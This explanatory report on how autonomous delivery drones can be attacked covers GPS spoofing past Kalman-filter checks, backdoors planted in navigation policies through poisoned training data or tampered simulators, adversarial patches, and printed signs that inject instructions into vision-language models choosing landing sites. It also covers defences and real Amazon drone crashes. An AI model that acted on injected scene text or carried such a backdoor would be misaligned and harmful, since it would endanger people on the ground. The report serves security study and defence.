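Jung and colleagues also argue that the position has a large influence because it enters the network late, after the image has gone through several layers. This is less convincing, because a network can learn to give image features as much weight as the task requires, and they didn't measure how much each input contributed to the output.

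In their unconstrained attack, Jung and colleagues assumed that the drone would accept any position it was given. The attacker knew the policy's parameters, the drone's true position and its depth camera's output, and could therefore calculate which false position would make the policy steer towards an obstacle. In the published example, the drone reversed its path and crashed, whereas without the attack it flew accurately to its destination. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker would find it hard to know all this in practice.

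### How a Kalman filter checks a position

A real autopilot doesn't accept every position it receives. As the Kalman filter predicts each new position before correcting it with a measurement, it can first check how far apart the two are. It also keeps an estimate of how wrong each is likely to be. One common form of the check calculates

r = |measured position − predicted position| / (g × √(σ_p² + σ_m²))

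where σ_p is the typical error of the prediction, σ_m is the typical error of the measurement, and g is the number of typical errors that the designers are willing to tolerate. If r is greater than 1, the filter ignores the measurement and continues with its prediction.

For example, if the prediction is typically wrong by 1 metre and the satellite fix by 2 metres, the combined typical error is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 metres. If g is 3, the filter accepts disagreements of up to 6.7 metres. It would use a fix 3 metres from the prediction and reject one 50 metres away. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, has a check of this kind, according to Jung and colleagues. If it rejects measurements for a long time, it treats this as a sign of spoofing or a faulty sensor.

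Designers can't make the tolerance very small, because genuine measurements also contain errors. Satellite signals bounce off buildings, and a gust can push the drone away from its predicted position. A filter that rejected every imperfect fix could lose the drone even without an attack, because it would have to rely on inertial sensors, whose errors grow quickly. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount b, the position error after time t is ½ × b × t². With b at 0.05 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres after 20 seconds and 90 metres after a minute.

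The check therefore limits how much a measurement may differ from the prediction, but it can't establish that either is correct. To find out whether the errors that get past it are large enough to cause a crash, Jung and colleagues ran PX4 in a simulator and fed it false satellite positions. The check didn't reject them, and PX4's position estimate ended up tens of metres from the drone's true position.

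They then tested the learned policy again in a different simulator, limiting the false positions to errors of the kind PX4 had accepted. An obstacle stood 100 metres ahead of the drone. The destination was 150 metres ahead, directly behind the obstacle in one test and 30 metres to the side in another. The drone hit the obstacle in both tests.

This constrained attack required much less knowledge. The attacker had no access to the policy's parameters or the depth image, but had to track the drone's true position from outside, for example by radar or by sight. The method also uses the positions of the obstacle and the destination, although Jung and colleagues say the attacker needs only the drone's position. An attacker could find a building's position on a map but would have to find out or guess where a package was going.

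This result is weaker evidence than a crash of a complete system would be, even in simulation. Jung and colleagues had difficulty connecting the policy to PX4, so they tested the two separately and the policy never flew on PX4's estimates. In a complete drone, turning to avoid an obstacle would affect the inertial readings, the filter's predictions and possibly the filter's response to the false signals. The paper gives example flight paths but no success rates. It also includes no test with random position errors of the same size, so some of the effect may occur because the policy handles any position error badly.

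The attack also exploits the use of one network for both navigation and avoidance. If the drone had a fixed avoidance rule, like the one in Amazon's 2019 design, a false position could still take it off its route but wouldn't necessarily weaken its reaction to an obstacle that the sensors detected correctly.

### Spoofing a real drone

The best-known field test took place in June 2012, more than a decade before these simulations. Todd Humphreys and his students took over a hovering drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico by spoofing its GPS signal, after a trial run in their university's football stadium. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) described the test as the first unequivocal demonstration that such a takeover was technically feasible. The US Department of Homeland Security had invited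 the team to attempt it.

The target was an $80,000 civilian helicopter drone of a type that police forces used. It was hovering 50 feet above the ground while the team transmitted false signals from a hilltop about half a mile away. The signals made the drone appear to be rising, so its autopilot descended to compensate. A safety pilot took manual control just before it would have hit the ground, according to *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), an account by WNCG, the university's wireless research group.

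The drone's Kalman filter combined satellite positions with readings from an altimeter, a magnetometer and inertial sensors. The drone still descended, even though an altimeter might have been expected to reveal a false climb. WNCG's account doesn't mention a learned controller, and the attack didn't need one. Any controller that relied on the same position estimate could have made the same mistake. Kerns, Shepard and colleagues later published the group's research as *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (2014) in the *Journal of Field Robotics*.

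The team had become interested in drones after the United States lost a military one over Iran in December 2011. An Iranian engineer said that he and others had captured it by spoofing. Humphreys doubted this because the drone probably had access to encrypted military signals, and the University of Texas at Austin also treated the claim as unproven. The White Sands test is much better evidence of spoofing, but it used a hovering aircraft and doesn't show how precisely an attacker could steer one along a delivery route.

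IEEE Spectrum's *Drones and GPS Spoofing Redux* quotes the industry's reply that some drones had backup navigation and that a human controller was always ready to intervene. A pilot did save the drone at White Sands, but that pilot was standing by for a spoofing test. A delivery drone's supervisor has less reason to suspect a false position and, in Amazon's 2019 design, cannot directly control the drone's altitude.

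Researchers also use spoofing to test learned policies in simulation. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) models it as a position error that stays constant throughout a simulated flight. The attacker needs no access to the policy, and according to the paper, such an attack is feasible partly because civilian navigation messages lack authentication. The paper also distinguishes these large, persistent errors from perturbations calculated from a network's parameters. Training a policy to withstand calculated perturbations may therefore leave it unprepared for spoofing.

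### Backdoors planted during training

An attacker can also tamper with a policy before it ever flies. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots, defines a backdoor as a hidden trigger embedded during training. The policy behaves normally until the trigger appears, then carries out the behaviour that the attacker chose. If τ(s) is the observation s with the trigger added, the attacker wants

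π(s) ≈ π_clean(s) and π(τ(s)) ≈ a*

where π_clean is the policy that the same training would have produced without tampering. Because the two policies act alike on ordinary observations, a test flight without the trigger is unlikely to reveal anything.

The attacker may not need to alter much data. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) studied a simulated driving policy trained to imitate recorded actions. The researchers added a trigger to some of the images but left the recorded actions unchanged, so a check for wrongly labelled actions would have found nothing. With 2.31% of the dataset altered, the trigger worked almost every time, and the policy still drove about as well as before when the trigger was absent.

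The evidence for drones comes from tests on images, not in flight. For *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (2025), Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues flew a drone over landing pads and extracted more than 5,000 images from the video. They put a trigger into 30% of the training images and trained a network to recognise landing areas. The network classified 96.4% of clean test images correctly, but only 73.3% of images with the trigger.

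This backdoor is fairly weak. The researchers tampered with almost a third of the network's training data, but it was still right about nearly three-quarters of the images meant to fool it. A descending drone would also see the same pad in many successive images, and the experiment didn't test whether occasional errors would change where it landed.

Experiments with wheeled robots provide stronger evidence, because the robots actually moved. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a navigation policy in simulation and ran it on a small indoor robot with a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The attacker could tamper with 5% of the training steps and place a printed trigger on the floor, but couldn't alter the lidar readings.

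Without the trigger, the robot with the backdoor reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a robot with an untampered policy. With the trigger in view, it did what the attacker had chosen in 83.5% of trials, which was to turn left, turn right, stop or drive straight towards an obstacle, depending on the experiment. In one of the runs shown in the paper, the robot drove into an obstacle although nobody had interfered with its lidar. As in Jung's simulation, a correct distance measurement didn't protect the vehicle, because the network combined it with an input that the attacker controlled.

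The lidar made the attack harder. Three earlier backdoor methods worked in only 21% to 57% of trials on the same robot. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the changing lidar readings, because the policy never received the trigger with quite the same readings twice. A drone would see a marking on the ground from many heights and angles, and at much higher speeds than this robot's maximum of 22 centimetres per second, so the success rate may be quite different in flight.

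The tampering can also happen in a simulator that the drone's developer got from someone else. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) altered a simulator so that it occasionally showed the trigger to the policy during training. If the policy then took any action other than the one the attacker had chosen, the simulator replaced its next few actions with random ones. Random actions usually earn little reward, so the policy learned to take the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appeared, although the attacker never saw or changed the rewards.

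In simulation, the attack worked 92.3% of the time on a robot crossing an intersection and 93.2% of the time on a robot carrying a ball to a table. Rathbun and colleagues then transferred the policies to real robots. When the trigger appeared, the first robot accelerated into another robot, and the second turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. The real-robot runs were demonstrations, so the two success rates apply only to the simulations.

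Developing software in-house, as Amazon described in 2019, would make it harder for an outsider to plant a backdoor. But a company that writes its own software may still train it in someone else's simulator or start from a public network, as Ahmari and colleagues did. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the developer can inspect, but acknowledge that an inspection could miss the tampering.

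## Misleading a drone with images and written signs

The printed trigger that misled Huang's indoor robot worked only because someone had tampered with the robot's training, but a printed image can also mislead a network without such tampering. Researchers call this kind of image an adversarial patch and usually compute it from the network's parameters. Printed words can also mislead a drone that uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. The model may treat words in the scene as facts or instructions.

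### How one image works in many views

A patch changes only a small part of the picture, but as strongly as a printer allows, whereas the adversarial perturbations described so far change many input numbers slightly. The attacker only has to put the patch where the camera will see it and needs no access to the drone's data.

As a drone moves, the patch appears in its camera images at different sizes, in different places and against different backgrounds. A pattern computed for one photograph may then stop working, so researchers compute one pattern for thousands of photographs. Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) did this in *Flying Adversarial Patches* for PULP-Frontnet, a public neural network that lets a very small drone follow a person. The network estimates the person's position relative to the drone from a camera image. The drone then moves to keep the person in the centre of its view,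 so a false estimate changes its course.

The attacker chooses several false positions p₁, p₂ and so on, and looks for one patch P that can produce them all. It does so by appearing in a different part of the picture for each:

minimise the average over photographs C of Σₖ ‖f(place(C, P, Tₖ)) − pₖ‖

Here f is the network, Tₖ is the patch's size and location in the picture, and "place" pastes the patch into the photograph.

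The patch works in many views because the search minimises its average error across them. Suppose one pattern produces exactly the intended false position in one view out of ten but misses by 2 metres in the other nine. Its average error is 1.8 metres. A pattern that misses by 0.3 metres in every view has a lower average, so the search selects it instead. Hanfeld and colleagues also varied the placements slightly at random, because an attacker can't hold a patch in exactly the planned spot.

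The researchers used 4,028 photographs and kept a tenth for testing. The patch worked better when they computed its placements along with its pattern than when they fixed the placements at random beforehand. They tested this white-box attack only on stored images, not in flight.

### Leading a drone away from a person

*Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* tested the attack in a laboratory with two small multirotors. The attacking drone carried two patches and could turn to show either one. Its software predicted where the victim would go in response to each available false position and picked the one that would bring the victim closest to the desired path. It then steered the attacking drone to where the patch would appear in the required part of the victim's view. The attacker therefore needed to know the victim's position throughout the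 flight, as well as the parameters of the victim's network.

The researchers measured how far the victim was, on average, from the path the attacker wanted it to follow.

| In the flight space with the victim | Mean distance from the attacker's path |
|---|---|
| A person only | 0.57 m |
| The attacking drone only | 0.47 m |
| Both | 0.34 m |

These numbers are weak evidence of precise control. The desired path ran only half a metre to either side of its centre, so a victim that hovered at the centre would never have been more than half a metre from its target. The best result was also partly luck, because the victim went back to following the person in the second half of that flight, and the person happened to walk in a way that reduced the error. The flights do show that the victim followed a patch instead of a person part of the time. The attacker had to fly slowly because the printed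 sheet caused a lot of drag.

The study also tested how closely the attacker's copy of the network must match the one on the drone, which runs a version with parameters rounded to integers to save computing power. With one method, a patch computed from the unrounded network had an average error of 0.192 on the rounded version, four times the 0.048 of a patch computed from the rounded version. With another method, the errors were 0.052 and 0.046. A minor change to a network can therefore weaken a patch, but doesn't always do so.

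### Pulling a tracking drone closer

In *FlyTrap*, a paper for the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, Xie, Fakih and colleagues attacked consumer drones that follow a person chosen by the user at a constant distance. When the tracked person opened an umbrella with a computed pattern on it, the drone flew towards them. Xie and colleagues note that such an attack could hinder the police but could also help someone defend themselves against a stalker.

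The attack exploits the way many of these drones judge distance. A tracking network draws a box around the person, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. The height of the box in the image is

h = F × H / d

where H is the height of the tracked object, d is its distance and F is a constant of the camera. If the network's box shrinks to a part of the umbrella with a height of r × H, the drone sees a smaller h, as if the person had moved away. It flies forwards until h returns to its original value, which happens at r times the original distance. A box that shrinks to half its height therefore brings a drone from 12 metres to 6. If the network picks out an even smaller part of the pattern at close range, the drone keeps coming.

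Xie and colleagues tested three products in ten flights each, without knowing their tracking networks.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 8 of 10 |

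At 9 metres someone could capture the drone with a net, and at half a metre they could hit it. The rates are rough because they are based on only ten flights. Six successes out of ten, for example, are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones crashed because, unlike the Mini 4 Pro, they don't check the tracking result.

Only one of the printed umbrellas fooled the commercial drones. The failure of the others suggests that the pattern mattered, not just the open umbrella. It also shows how much less effective a patch can be when the attacker doesn't know the network. On a measure that averages success over many thresholds, patterns designed to keep working at close range scored 53.6% on the open-source networks they were made for but only 4.0% on other networks. A simpler design scored lower on its own network, at 33.9%, but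 higher on others, at 13.1%.

The paper also reports a 100% success rate for bringing a drone within half a metre in a white-box test, but the drone wasn't flying. From seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, an experimenter carried it forwards until the box returned to its original size. This is a reasonable way to check the geometry, but it leaves out momentum, wind and the autopilot's limits.

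Xie and colleagues then tested three published defences that look for inconsistencies. PercepGuard checks whether the tracking box changes over time the way a pedestrian's would. VOGUES compares the tracker with a separate object detector and checks the person's posture.

| | PercepGuard alarms | VOGUES alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tracking | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Person with an ordinary umbrella | Not reported | 66.3% |
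| Original attack | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Attack designed with the defence in mind | 2.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard caught most of the original attacks but hardly any once the researchers adapted them to it. VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time, but it did so even more often for an ordinary umbrella, so its alarms would be of little use when people are carrying umbrellas. The third defence, VisionGuard, checks for abrupt changes in the drone's own motion. It missed the attack at every setting in a simulated flight because the tracker's errors and the drone's movement both changed smoothly.

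### Signs that a drone can read

An attacker can use a written sign without hiding a pattern in it. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed readable text in scenes where a vision-language model was making decisions for a vehicle. In one task, a drone has to make an emergency landing and sends the model a photograph of two rooftops, one empty and one crowded. The model compares the people and obstacles on each and picks the safer roof. The attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof.

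The model can fail because the same network receives both the operator's question and the words on the sign, with no reliable label for who wrote them. Security researchers call this weakness prompt injection. In a related test with a small road vehicle, GPT-4o's answer mentioned an obstacle and a possible collision but recommended driving on because of the sign.

Burbano and colleagues searched for effective wording and colours by trying signs on the model and observing its answers. This is a black-box attack, but the attacker must know which model the drone uses and how the operator words the question. They attacked GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5-8B, a smaller model with public parameters. Their tracking task used CloudTrack, a system for finding a described object from a drone. The sign made the model identify the wrong car as a particular police car. The table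 shows the percentage of attempts in which the model gave the attacker's answer.

| Task and images | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, images used to design the sign | 0% | 72.8% | 15.5% | 66.4% |
| Landing, new images | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Tracking, images used to design the sign | 0% | 92.0% | 14.5% | 92.5% |
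| Tracking, new images | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

The paper's introduction gives a figure of 95.5% for tracking, but the highest in its results is 92.5%. All these images came from a simulator. InternVL sometimes chose the wrong roof even when there was no sign, so the sign's effect on new landing images was about 30 percentage points.

The researchers also ran the landing task in a closed loop in AirSim, a drone simulator. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but chose a roof with debris on it in 92% of runs when the sign was present. The higher figure doesn't mean that flight makes the attack stronger, because the scene was different and every run repeated the same approach path.

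For the physical tests, Burbano and colleagues printed signs and photographed them from a small ground vehicle, not a drone, with another vehicle blocking the way. GPT-4o gave the dangerous answer for 87.8% of photographs when the sign was on the other vehicle and 92.5% when it stood nearby, compared with 4.3% without a sign. InternVL did so for 54.3% and 42.1%, compared with 17.4% without a sign. These percentages describe the models' answers to photographs, so they aren't collision rates.

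Wording mattered more than appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, a sign with well-chosen colours but poor wording succeeded 6.3% of the time. Better wording in plain colours raised this to 25.5%, and choosing both together raised it to 72.8%. A conventional patch did much worse on another model, LLaVA-1.6. It succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image, and 40% when it covered 64%, which would be hard to arrange on a real roof. Burbano and colleagues think the model's step-by-step reasoning makes it harder to mislead with a pattern, while a sign influences that reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because the signs weren't tested on LLaVA.

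### Newer models and a possible defence

GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 both date from 2024. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) repeated the rooftop attack on Qwen, an open model, and the model chose the occupied roof. They show one case and give no success rate for landing.

Their larger tests cover seven models, the newest being GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, on image editing and household robot tasks. They put short pieces of text, some misleading and some giving useful warnings, into images and checked whether the model's plan shifted from the user's instruction towards the text. In one comparison, GPT-4o followed misleading text in 8.0% of cases and helpful text in 65.0%. GPT-5 could read the text but rarely used it in its plans, following 0% of the misleading text and 3.7% of the helpful text.

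GPT-5's result doesn't show that a newer model would resist the rooftop sign. Chang's text was simpler than the signs Burbano and colleagues refined, and it conflicted with an explicit instruction. In the landing task, the operator asks for a safe roof without naming one, so a sign can mislead the model while seeming to help with the request.

Other evidence suggests the weakness is widespread. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested printed text on ten models without knowing what the user would ask. They report success rates of 70% to 98% in simulation and over 80% on a ground vehicle with a camera, despite changes in distance, lighting and motion blur. An operator therefore can't rely on keeping the question secret as a defence.

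Burbano and colleagues discuss defences but don't test any. Chang and colleagues tested a design that splits the task into three calls to the model. The first lists all the text in the image, the second judges whether that text is a legitimate warning or an attempt to change the task, and the third makes the plan. With this design, GPT-5 followed 97% of the helpful text and still none of the misleading text. The weakest model, DeepSeek-VL, followed only 38% of the helpful text. In the rooftop case, the design compared the sign with the people visible on the roof and rejected it.

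A simpler filter that removed all text blocked every misleading instruction, but it also blocked every useful one. The three-step design keeps useful instructions but takes three model calls instead of one, which could be too slow for a drone that has to land quickly. An attacker could also write a sign designed to get past the judging step, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers will adapt. PercepGuard's results against the umbrella show how far a detection rate can fall when attackers adapt.

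### What the attacker has to know

The experiments differ most in how much the attacker knew and how close the test came to real use.

| Experiment | Victim | Attacker's knowledge | Most realistic drone test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* | Small drone following a person | The network's parameters and the victim's position | Laboratory flights |
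| Xie and colleagues | Consumer drones tracking a person | Parameters of other tracking networks | Flights of commercial products |
| Burbano and colleagues | Simulated drone choosing a roof | The model's answers and the operator's question | Closed-loop simulation |

Keeping a network's parameters secret gives some protection against patches, since most of the umbrellas failed on commercial drones, but it gives little protection against written signs. Burbano and colleagues found that full access to InternVL's parameters barely improved their attack, because the sign relies on an ability to read that many models share. The umbrella is still the strongest evidence that a printed object can affect how a commercial drone flies, while the evidence for signs on drones comes entirely from simulation.

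### From following people to choosing a drop point

A delivery drone flies to coordinates rather than following a person at a fixed distance. The flights that led a drone away from a person, or pulled one towards an umbrella, therefore provide little evidence about whether a printed image could divert a parcel on its way to the customer. A print could matter only if the drone were using its camera to choose its course. Even then, a drone flying at 20 metres per second with a camera that covers 40 metres of ground along its path would have the print in view for only two seconds.

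Cameras can also help a drone estimate its own movement, a technique called visual odometry. Hanfeld and colleagues report that Nemcovsky and colleagues severely distorted such estimates of distance travelled by placing patches at fixed positions in simulated and real scenes. This could matter for a delivery drone that uses its cameras as a backup for satellite positioning. The patches would act like a false position signal, but only while they were in view.

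The attack is more plausible at the customer's address, where the drone descends slowly, looks at the same small area for many seconds and uses learned vision to decide whether the area is clear. Whoever controls the yard can also predict what the drone will see, which helps an attacker tailor a sign to that view. Burbano and colleagues designed signs for individual landing images, and these succeeded on 84% of those images, compared with 73% for a general sign. The tailored signs succeeded on only 48% of new images.

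A misleading print could cause two errors. If the network detects a person who isn't there, the drone cancels the delivery or moves to another spot. If it misses a person who is there, the drone may descend or drop a package too close to them. The second error is more dangerous. Thys and colleagues, whose method Hanfeld's group built on, made patches that stopped a common object detector from finding people. But they put the patches on the people, and their result doesn't establish what a drone would detect from directly above.

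Stereo vision, which Amazon's earlier drone ran alongside its trained networks, would catch some of these errors and could have detected the debris on the roof in AirSim. But it can't distinguish a flat lawn from a flat road, so a drone that relies on a network to do that needs another source, such as a map, to confirm the result.

The rooftop attack is closest to the task of choosing a landing site, but it applies only if an operator lets a vision-language model make that choice. Amazon, Wing and Zipline don't publicly describe doing so. In the experiments, the model's answer was final. A drone could instead limit the model to sites that a map and distance sensors had already accepted, so that a sign couldn't send it to a site that failed those checks.

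Burbano and colleagues object to removing a robot's ability to read because it may need to obey an unexpected warning or a person directing traffic. The objection is weaker for a parcel drone, which already has its destination and can abandon a delivery when its confidence is low. Its designers could let written warnings stop a descent but never treat writing as evidence that a site is safe. A malicious sign could then cancel a delivery, but it couldn't make the drone land among people.

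## What a diverted drone can hit

A hijacked delivery drone can collide with another aircraft or hit a building or a person. Its planned route gives some protection against both. Gulf News' *Amazon set to expand drone delivery of lightweight packages* reports that Amazon's drones will mostly fly over suburbs, well away from skyscrapers and major airports. But a diverted drone loses that protection. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* gives the MK30's service radius as about 7.5 miles, so the drone must carry enough energy for a 15-mile round trip. A diverted drone could therefore reach many places that nobody had checked for that flight.

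### Finding other aircraft

Helicopters, small planes, gliders and crop dusters often fly below 500 feet, and the MK30 flies at up to 400 feet. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) officials told GAO that their agency had investigated 37 US drone incidents between 2006 and October 2024, and that five were midair collisions between a drone and a crewed aircraft. GAO doesn't specify what kinds of drone were involved.

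ADS-B gives a drone the most warning. Crewed aircraft that use it broadcast at least once a second, and one drone company told GAO that its drones can pick up these signals from a few miles away. If a drone flying at 33 metres per second detects a helicopter approaching head-on at 60 metres per second from 3 miles away, it has about 50 seconds to react. Some radars update only every 12 seconds, the slow end of the range GAO gives, and in that time the two aircraft would get more than a kilometre closer.

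Many of the aircraft a drone could meet at low altitude don't broadcast their position. Gliders and balloons often have no electrical system to power the equipment. Crop dusters and some helicopters stay outside the airspace where the FAA requires broadcasting. Military and police aircraft may have permission to switch the equipment off. Hills can also block the signal of an aircraft that does broadcast.

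Other methods can find these aircraft, but each has gaps. GAO's findings come mostly from interviews with about two dozen companies, associations, research groups and agencies, so they describe how each method can fail but not how often.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-B receiver | Aircraft that broadcast, up to a few miles away | Aircraft that don't broadcast, or that are behind hills |
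| Cameras | Any aircraft in view | Aircraft in cloud or darkness; birds that look like aircraft |
| Microphones | Any aircraft loud enough to hear, and its rough direction | Aircraft masked by wind or road noise |
| Ground radar | Any aircraft in its coverage area, day or night | Aircraft beyond its short range |

The difficulty with birds is also a security problem, because an attacker has more ways to provoke a detour if the drone treats every bird as a possible aircraft.

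Another drone is even harder to find, because the FAA generally prohibits drones from broadcasting ADS-B. The concern is that there could soon be enough drones for their signals to crowd out those of crewed aircraft. A helicopter pilot's ADS-B display therefore won't normally show a diverted delivery drone, and neither will the receiver on another company's drone. Operators in North Texas keep their drones apart by sharing flight plans, and US transport officials told GAO that a key part of such systems is checking that each drone stays in its assigned zone. If the check relies on the position the drone reports, a false position can defeat it, just as it can mislead a human supervisor.

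### How a false position hides a real aircraft

FAA officials told GAO that a second detection method would still work if someone spoofed or jammed GPS. That is true of cameras and microphones, but less so of ground radar. An ADS-B message gives the other aircraft's position on the map, and the drone has to subtract its own estimated position to find out how far away the aircraft is:

calculated separation = broadcast position − drone's estimated position

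Any error in the drone's own position therefore becomes an error in the separation it calculates. Suppose a helicopter is 300 metres east of a drone, and false satellite signals shift the drone's estimate of its own position 200 metres too far west. The drone calculates a separation of 500 metres. If its software starts to avoid aircraft at 400 metres, it does nothing, even though the helicopter broadcasts its correct position and the drone's receiver for those broadcasts is working.

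A camera or microphone on the drone measures the direction to the helicopter from the drone's true position, so the false position doesn't affect it. A ground radar, like ADS-B, gives the helicopter's position on a map, and the drone or its operator still has to subtract the drone's false position to work out where the helicopter is relative to the drone. The radar would avoid this error only if it also tracked the drone.

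Interference can also affect the crewed aircraft, since ADS-B positions come from GPS. According to *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026), a page from Humphreys' Radionavigation Laboratory in Texas, GPS jamming near White Sands Missile Range caused a series of near misses before a medical flight crashed there in May 2026. The Army had placed the jammers to stop its own spoofing tests from misleading civilian aircraft. The NTSB has issued only a preliminary report on what part the jamming played. Although the aircraft was crewed, the case suggests that a drone could also receive bad position data from equipment that nobody had aimed at it.

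Officials at the US Department of Transportation told GAO that ADS-B alone isn't a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid aircraft, partly because of false and missing data. Private pilots' groups want every drone to carry a second detection system. That will matter more if the FAA adopts its proposal to give some drones right of way over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast. Some drone companies object that extra sensors add weight, and a heavier drone does more damage in a collision. Amazon has sided with the pilots, and its drone division left an industry group, the Commercial Drone Alliance, over the dispute, according to Gamereactor's *Amazon drone unit quits industry group over safety dispute*, which cites a letter seen by Reuters. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the requirement, because its drone already carries such a system and some competitors would have to add one.

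### Crashes in commercial service

Five of Amazon's MK30 drones hit obstacles in four incidents between October 2025 and November 2026. Neither the federal records nor the press coverage attributes any of the incidents to an attack, but they show what a drone can hit when something goes wrong.

Two drones hit a crane in Tolleson, Arizona, that had gone up after Amazon's morning scan of the area. The next scan wasn't due until about midday. The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane operator estimated the top of the crane at 197.3 feet, so a drone exactly on its route would have cleared it by less than 3 feet. Weather is an unlikely explanation, because the federal record on NTSB Reports (2025) lists daylight, calm wind and 10 miles of visibility.

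The first drone's data stopped when it was about 200 feet up and 150 feet west of the crane, but the operator estimated that both drones struck the crane at 150 to 165 feet. Either the first drone dropped at least 35 feet in the last second or two, or one of the figures is wrong. The second drone descended from about 200 feet to 60 feet before it lost contact, and according to FLYING it is unclear whether this happened before or after it hit the crane.

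That drone arrived at about 09:58, nine minutes after the first, and nothing stopped it from flying into the same crane. NTSB Reports (2025) lists its crash as a separate entry. The next day, an Amazon spokesperson said the company had finished an internal review and was confident that there was no issue with the drones or their technology, according to Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. Amazon also introduced more inspections for cranes. Better inspections would keep the map more up to date, but they don't explain why two drones with obstacle sensors failed to avoid a crane in clear weather. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into one object pointed to a systemic problem.

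Two other drones hit overhead cables as they climbed away from deliveries. In Waco, Texas, in November 2025, a cable caught one of the drone's six propellers. The drone's motors then shut down and it came down under control, according to The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable*. Amazon said this "was not a crash" but an automatic emergency landing that worked as designed.

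The second cable strike, in Huntington Woods, near Detroit, on 20 November 2026, ended worse. A drone had just delivered a bottle of shampoo to a customer's back yard when it hit a fibre-optic cable and lost a propeller. It wobbled out of control and came to rest between a neighbour's garage roof and power lines. The electricity company had to disconnect a line, and the recovery took about three hours, according to Infobae's *Un dron de Amazon chocó contra un garaje durante una entrega* (2026). Amazon's tests with one motor stopped evidently don't guarantee that the drone can recover after a cable strike, which may also pull it sideways or damage other parts.

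Amazon says the MK30 can detect obstacles that satellite images may not show, such as clotheslines, according to Arab 48's *السلطات الأميركية تحقق في سقوط مسيّرة توصيل تابعة لـ"أمازون" فوق منزل* (2026). But an Amazon drone hit a fiber-optic cable, which is about as thin as a clothesline, so either the detection is unreliable or it doesn't cover every direction and phase of flight. In Javed's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*, the head of Airspace Link, which helps coordinate drone traffic, including Amazon's, says some low-altitude locations aren't mapped well enough and suggests more detection on the aircraft itself.

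Both drones had descended to the yard without touching the cable, so unless the cable moved, they must have climbed along a slightly different line. In yards like these, a position error of a metre or two could determine whether a drone hits something. In Jung's simulation, the PX4 autopilot accepted errors of tens of metres.

The crash in Richardson, Texas, on 4 February 2026 is the least understood. Ryan's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* reports that a resident who was filming the drone said it moved slowly towards an apartment building before fragments fell. It landed on a pavement and gave off smoke, but firefighters found no fire, according to UAS Vision's *Amazon Delivery Drone Crashes in North Texas*. An error in the drone's estimate of its position, a failure to detect the wall or a failing motor could each look like this from the ground.

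No official finding on cause has appeared for any of the four.

| Incident | FAA | NTSB | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolleson | Opened an investigation | Issued factual reports without a probable cause | Fox Business, NTSB Reports |
| Waco | Opened an investigation | Declined to investigate | FLYING |
| Richardson | Still investigating in November 2026 | No investigation mentioned | Arab 48 |
| Huntington Woods | Investigating; preliminary report gives no cause | Still undecided in late November 2026 | Infobae, Arab 48 |

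Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* describes the NTSB as already investigating the Huntington Woods crash. The NTSB may have decided to investigate after the other reports, or "investigating" may refer to the agency's initial collection of information.

Two earlier test crashes more closely resemble what a spoofing attack would do. In December 2024, incorrect altitude readings caused two MK30s to crash at Amazon's test range in Oregon during trials of a software upgrade, according to FLYING. The NTSB found that there was no rain in the area that day, contrary to an earlier Bloomberg report that rain had interfered with the sensors. Amazon later paused its service because of a separate concern that dust could disturb the altitude sensors. The crashes show that a false altitude can bring down an MK30, but not whether an attacker could produce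 the same readings or whether the current software would still accept them.

### Would anyone notice an attack?

Coverage of these crashes includes no confirmed attack on a delivery drone's sensors or policy, but it concerns only four incidents at one company, so it can't establish whether an attack has happened elsewhere. In Tolleson, at least, a large false position is unlikely because the first drone's recorded track ended close to the crane it hit. If the drone's position data had been badly wrong, the track would have ended away from the crane.

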